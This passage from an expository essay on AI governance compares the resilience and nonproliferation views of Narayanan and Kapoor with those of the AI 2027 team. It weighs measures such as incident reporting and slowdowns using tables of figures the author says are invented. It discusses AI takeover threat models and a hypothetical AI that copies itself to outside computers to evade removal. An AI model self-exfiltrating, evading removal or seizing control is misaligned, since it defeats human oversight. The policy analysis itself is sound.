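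*Nonproliferation* means limiting the number of actors who can obtain powerful AI. Governments can restrict chip exports, require developers to hold a licence, or ban open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such limits can last. Many organisations already publish their code, data and methods, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware keep making equally capable models cheaper to build. Criminals will ignore licences, and as powerful AI gets cheaper, governments would need increasingly harsh surveillance to enforce the rules.

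Even if the limits worked, they would create single points of failure. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Similarly, if thousands of services rely on the same AI model, one flaw exposes them all. A society that relies on keeping AI scarce is also poorly prepared if someone steals a model or the model's training turns out to have failed. And if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees can study them in depth.

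Narayanan and Kapoor add that central control can give AI more power. A developer who distrusts users may let the AI decide which requests are safe, then give it access to people's search histories to improve those decisions. An AI would need this kind of autonomy and access to take over.

They prefer *resilience*, the capacity to limit and absorb harm from whatever source it comes. They borrow a definition from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, for whom a resilient system can suffer shocks "while retaining essentially the same function, structure, feedbacks". Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

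- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the ability to respond, through research, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- direct defences, such as early-warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, and AI tools for the people who repair software
- spreading power, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

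They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they help regardless of what AI turns out to be. They concede that the fourth might make a superintelligence harder to control, but would still pursue it cautiously while preparing to change course if AI develops differently.

The argument about single points of failure is strong, and the earlier calculation with ten defence systems supports it. The argument about enforcement is weaker, because a limit can be useful even if some people evade it. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and today nine do. Software is harder for inspectors to count than uranium. But keeping a dangerous model away from most criminals for even two years would give people time to repair what it could attack.

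A more serious problem is that resilience only works if society survives the first shock. Cities rebuild after floods, and hospitals prepare better for the next epidemic, but after a takeover nobody would be able to apply the lessons. Narayanan and Kapoor partly answer this, since early warning and better software also make the first shock less likely to do harm. But stockpiles and elections don't help once an AI controls the people who would use them. The AI Futures Project rejects their view that governments can classify takeover as a speculative risk and give it low priority. If the worst shock comes once and without warning, it is also risky to wait and see whether the threat is real.

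Open release is also permanent. A government that changes its mind can stop the next model, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have copied. Narayanan and Kapoor's readiness to change course therefore helps much less with open models than with the rest of their programme. This matters less if defences improve, and more if people learn to make the copies more capable at little cost.

### What the opponents agree on

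In July 2025 Kapoor and a member of the *AI 2027* team attended a workshop where participants spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find hardly any. The workshop led to a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), which Kokotajlo and two of his co-authors also signed.

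Both camps agree that nobody has solved alignment and that tests often won't reveal a misaligned model. People should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe if it is. This comes close to a design basis for AI. Both camps would not let today's AI run data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions by itself. They want independent audits, published safety reports, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that understand what the companies are doing. They also think it would be dangerous for a company to go through an intelligence explosion in secret, though Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that one will happen.

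Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed or stopped being useful if AI that matches top humans at virtually everything is built and in use within a decade. The *AI 2027* team agrees that AI will be a fairly normal technology until such AI arrives. The two sides still disagree about what would control it. The *AI 2027* team expects every safeguard except alignment to fail as AI becomes superhuman.

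Kapoor and colleagues make no recommendation about open models or a general slowdown. The agreement covers only measures that are useful whichever view is right, which excludes these two. Either may still be worthwhile, but a planner needs another way to judge them.

### Four measures in three possible worlds

The planner can compare measures by asking what each would do in three worlds: one where AI takeover is impossible, one where many AIs together could take over but no single AI could, and one where a single AI could.

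| Measure | Takeover impossible | Danger from many AIs | Danger from a single AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Helps against accidents and crime | Helps to reveal cooperation between AIs | Helps if there are signs before it acts |
| Hardening infrastructure | Helps against hackers, storms and sabotage | Helps | Helps a little; wasted if its lead is overwhelming |
| Limits on open release | Harms competition, research and defenders | Helps if copies without safeguards are the main threat | May help governments watch developers, or harm by lengthening the leader's lead |
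| Coordinated slowdown | Harms by delaying useful AI | Helps by giving defenders time | Helps if the leader obeys; harms if only careful companies do |

Words like these don't show how to weigh a small benefit in a likely world against a large one in an unlikely world. Suppose there is a 97% chance that takeover is impossible, a 2% chance that many AIs are dangerous, and a 1% chance that a single AI is. Each dangerous world has a 10% risk of a $100 trillion catastrophe, so the single-AI world contributes the planner's earlier figure of 0.1%. The next table gives each measure's net benefit in trillions of dollars. The figures are invented, and the −1 for limits on open release is the most doubtful, since it depends on the longer lead mattering more than the closer monitoring.

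| Measure | Takeover impossible | Many AIs | Single AI | Expected value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | +0.02 | +1 | +1 | +0.05 | 5 |
| Hardening infrastructure | +0.1 | +3 | +0.5 | +0.16 | 5.5 |
| Limits on open release | −0.1 | +2 | −1 | −0.07 | 7 |
| Coordinated slowdown | −1 | +5 | +6 | −0.81 | 1.1 |

*Regret* is the shortfall from the best option in the same world, as in the example of the dying lake. If a single AI is dangerous, the slowdown gains 6 and hardening only 0.5, so hardening has a regret of 5.5. If takeover is impossible, hardening is best at 0.1 and the slowdown loses 1, so the slowdown has a regret of 1.1. A planner using minimax regret therefore chooses the slowdown. By expected value, the slowdown is easily the worst of the four options, because it does harm in the world that is 97% likely.

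A measure is *robust* if it helps, or at least does no harm, even when the assumptions behind it are wrong. Incident reporting and hardening have a positive figure in every column, so someone who sees a 3% chance of living in a dangerous world and someone who sees a 30% chance can both support them. They would disagree about the slowdown, which becomes worthwhile when that chance reaches about 16%, if the many-AI world stays twice as likely as the single-AI one. But if a single AI is dangerous, reporting and hardening together remove only a small part of the risk, and a planner who accepted only robust measures would never do more.

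She can adopt several measures at once and leave others for later. Timing matters because some decisions can't be reversed. If she delays an open release and the model turns out to be harmless, she can allow it next year, and people will have lost a year's use of it. If she allows it and the model turns out to be dangerous, she can't undo the release. So a short delay can be sensible even when a permanent ban would do more harm than good. Temporary limits tend to stay in place, though, especially when they protect large companies from cheap competition.

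A slowdown is only partly reversible. Governments can end it, but they can't give lost time back to patients who needed a treatment sooner. If a careless company or country ignored the rules and took the lead, ending the slowdown wouldn't put the previous leaders back ahead either.

Waiting for evidence may be better than deciding now. Suppose clear evidence in two years will show which world people live in. The planner could then slow AI down only in the dangerous worlds. This would be worth 2% × $5 trillion + 1% × $6 trillion, or $160 billion. If starting late loses a quarter of the benefit, waiting is still worth $120 billion, whereas slowing down today loses $810 billion.

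But the evidence has to be good. If it wrongly indicates danger in one in ten harmless worlds, the unnecessary slowdowns cost about $97 billion and use up most of the gain. If it also comes too late in half of the dangerous worlds, the benefit falls to $60 billion and the plan loses money. The value of waiting depends on how fast AI develops and how well people watch it. Someone who expects a sudden takeoff has good reason to act earlier, on weaker evidence. Incident reporting is worth more than the table shows, because it can improve every later decision.

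Waiting for evidence also works only if people can act on it when it arrives. Rival states won't slow down together unless they can check on one another, and developing a way to monitor data centres takes time. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* that establishing a safe way to live with AI requires enough stability among competing powers. Negotiating and testing an inspection system costs far less than a slowdown, and a government that never uses the system loses little.

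The planner should also say beforehand what would change her mind. Kapoor, Kokotajlo and their co-authors are working on measurements that could show which camp's forecast is proving right. The Institute for Security and Technology has warning levels, but nobody has to act when level 2 is reached. A government could commit in advance to a specific response to a warning sign, such as halting the largest training runs for three months if an AI copies itself to outside computers and evades removal for a week. If ministers choose the sign only after such an event, the companies involved will have strong reason to argue that the event doesn't count.
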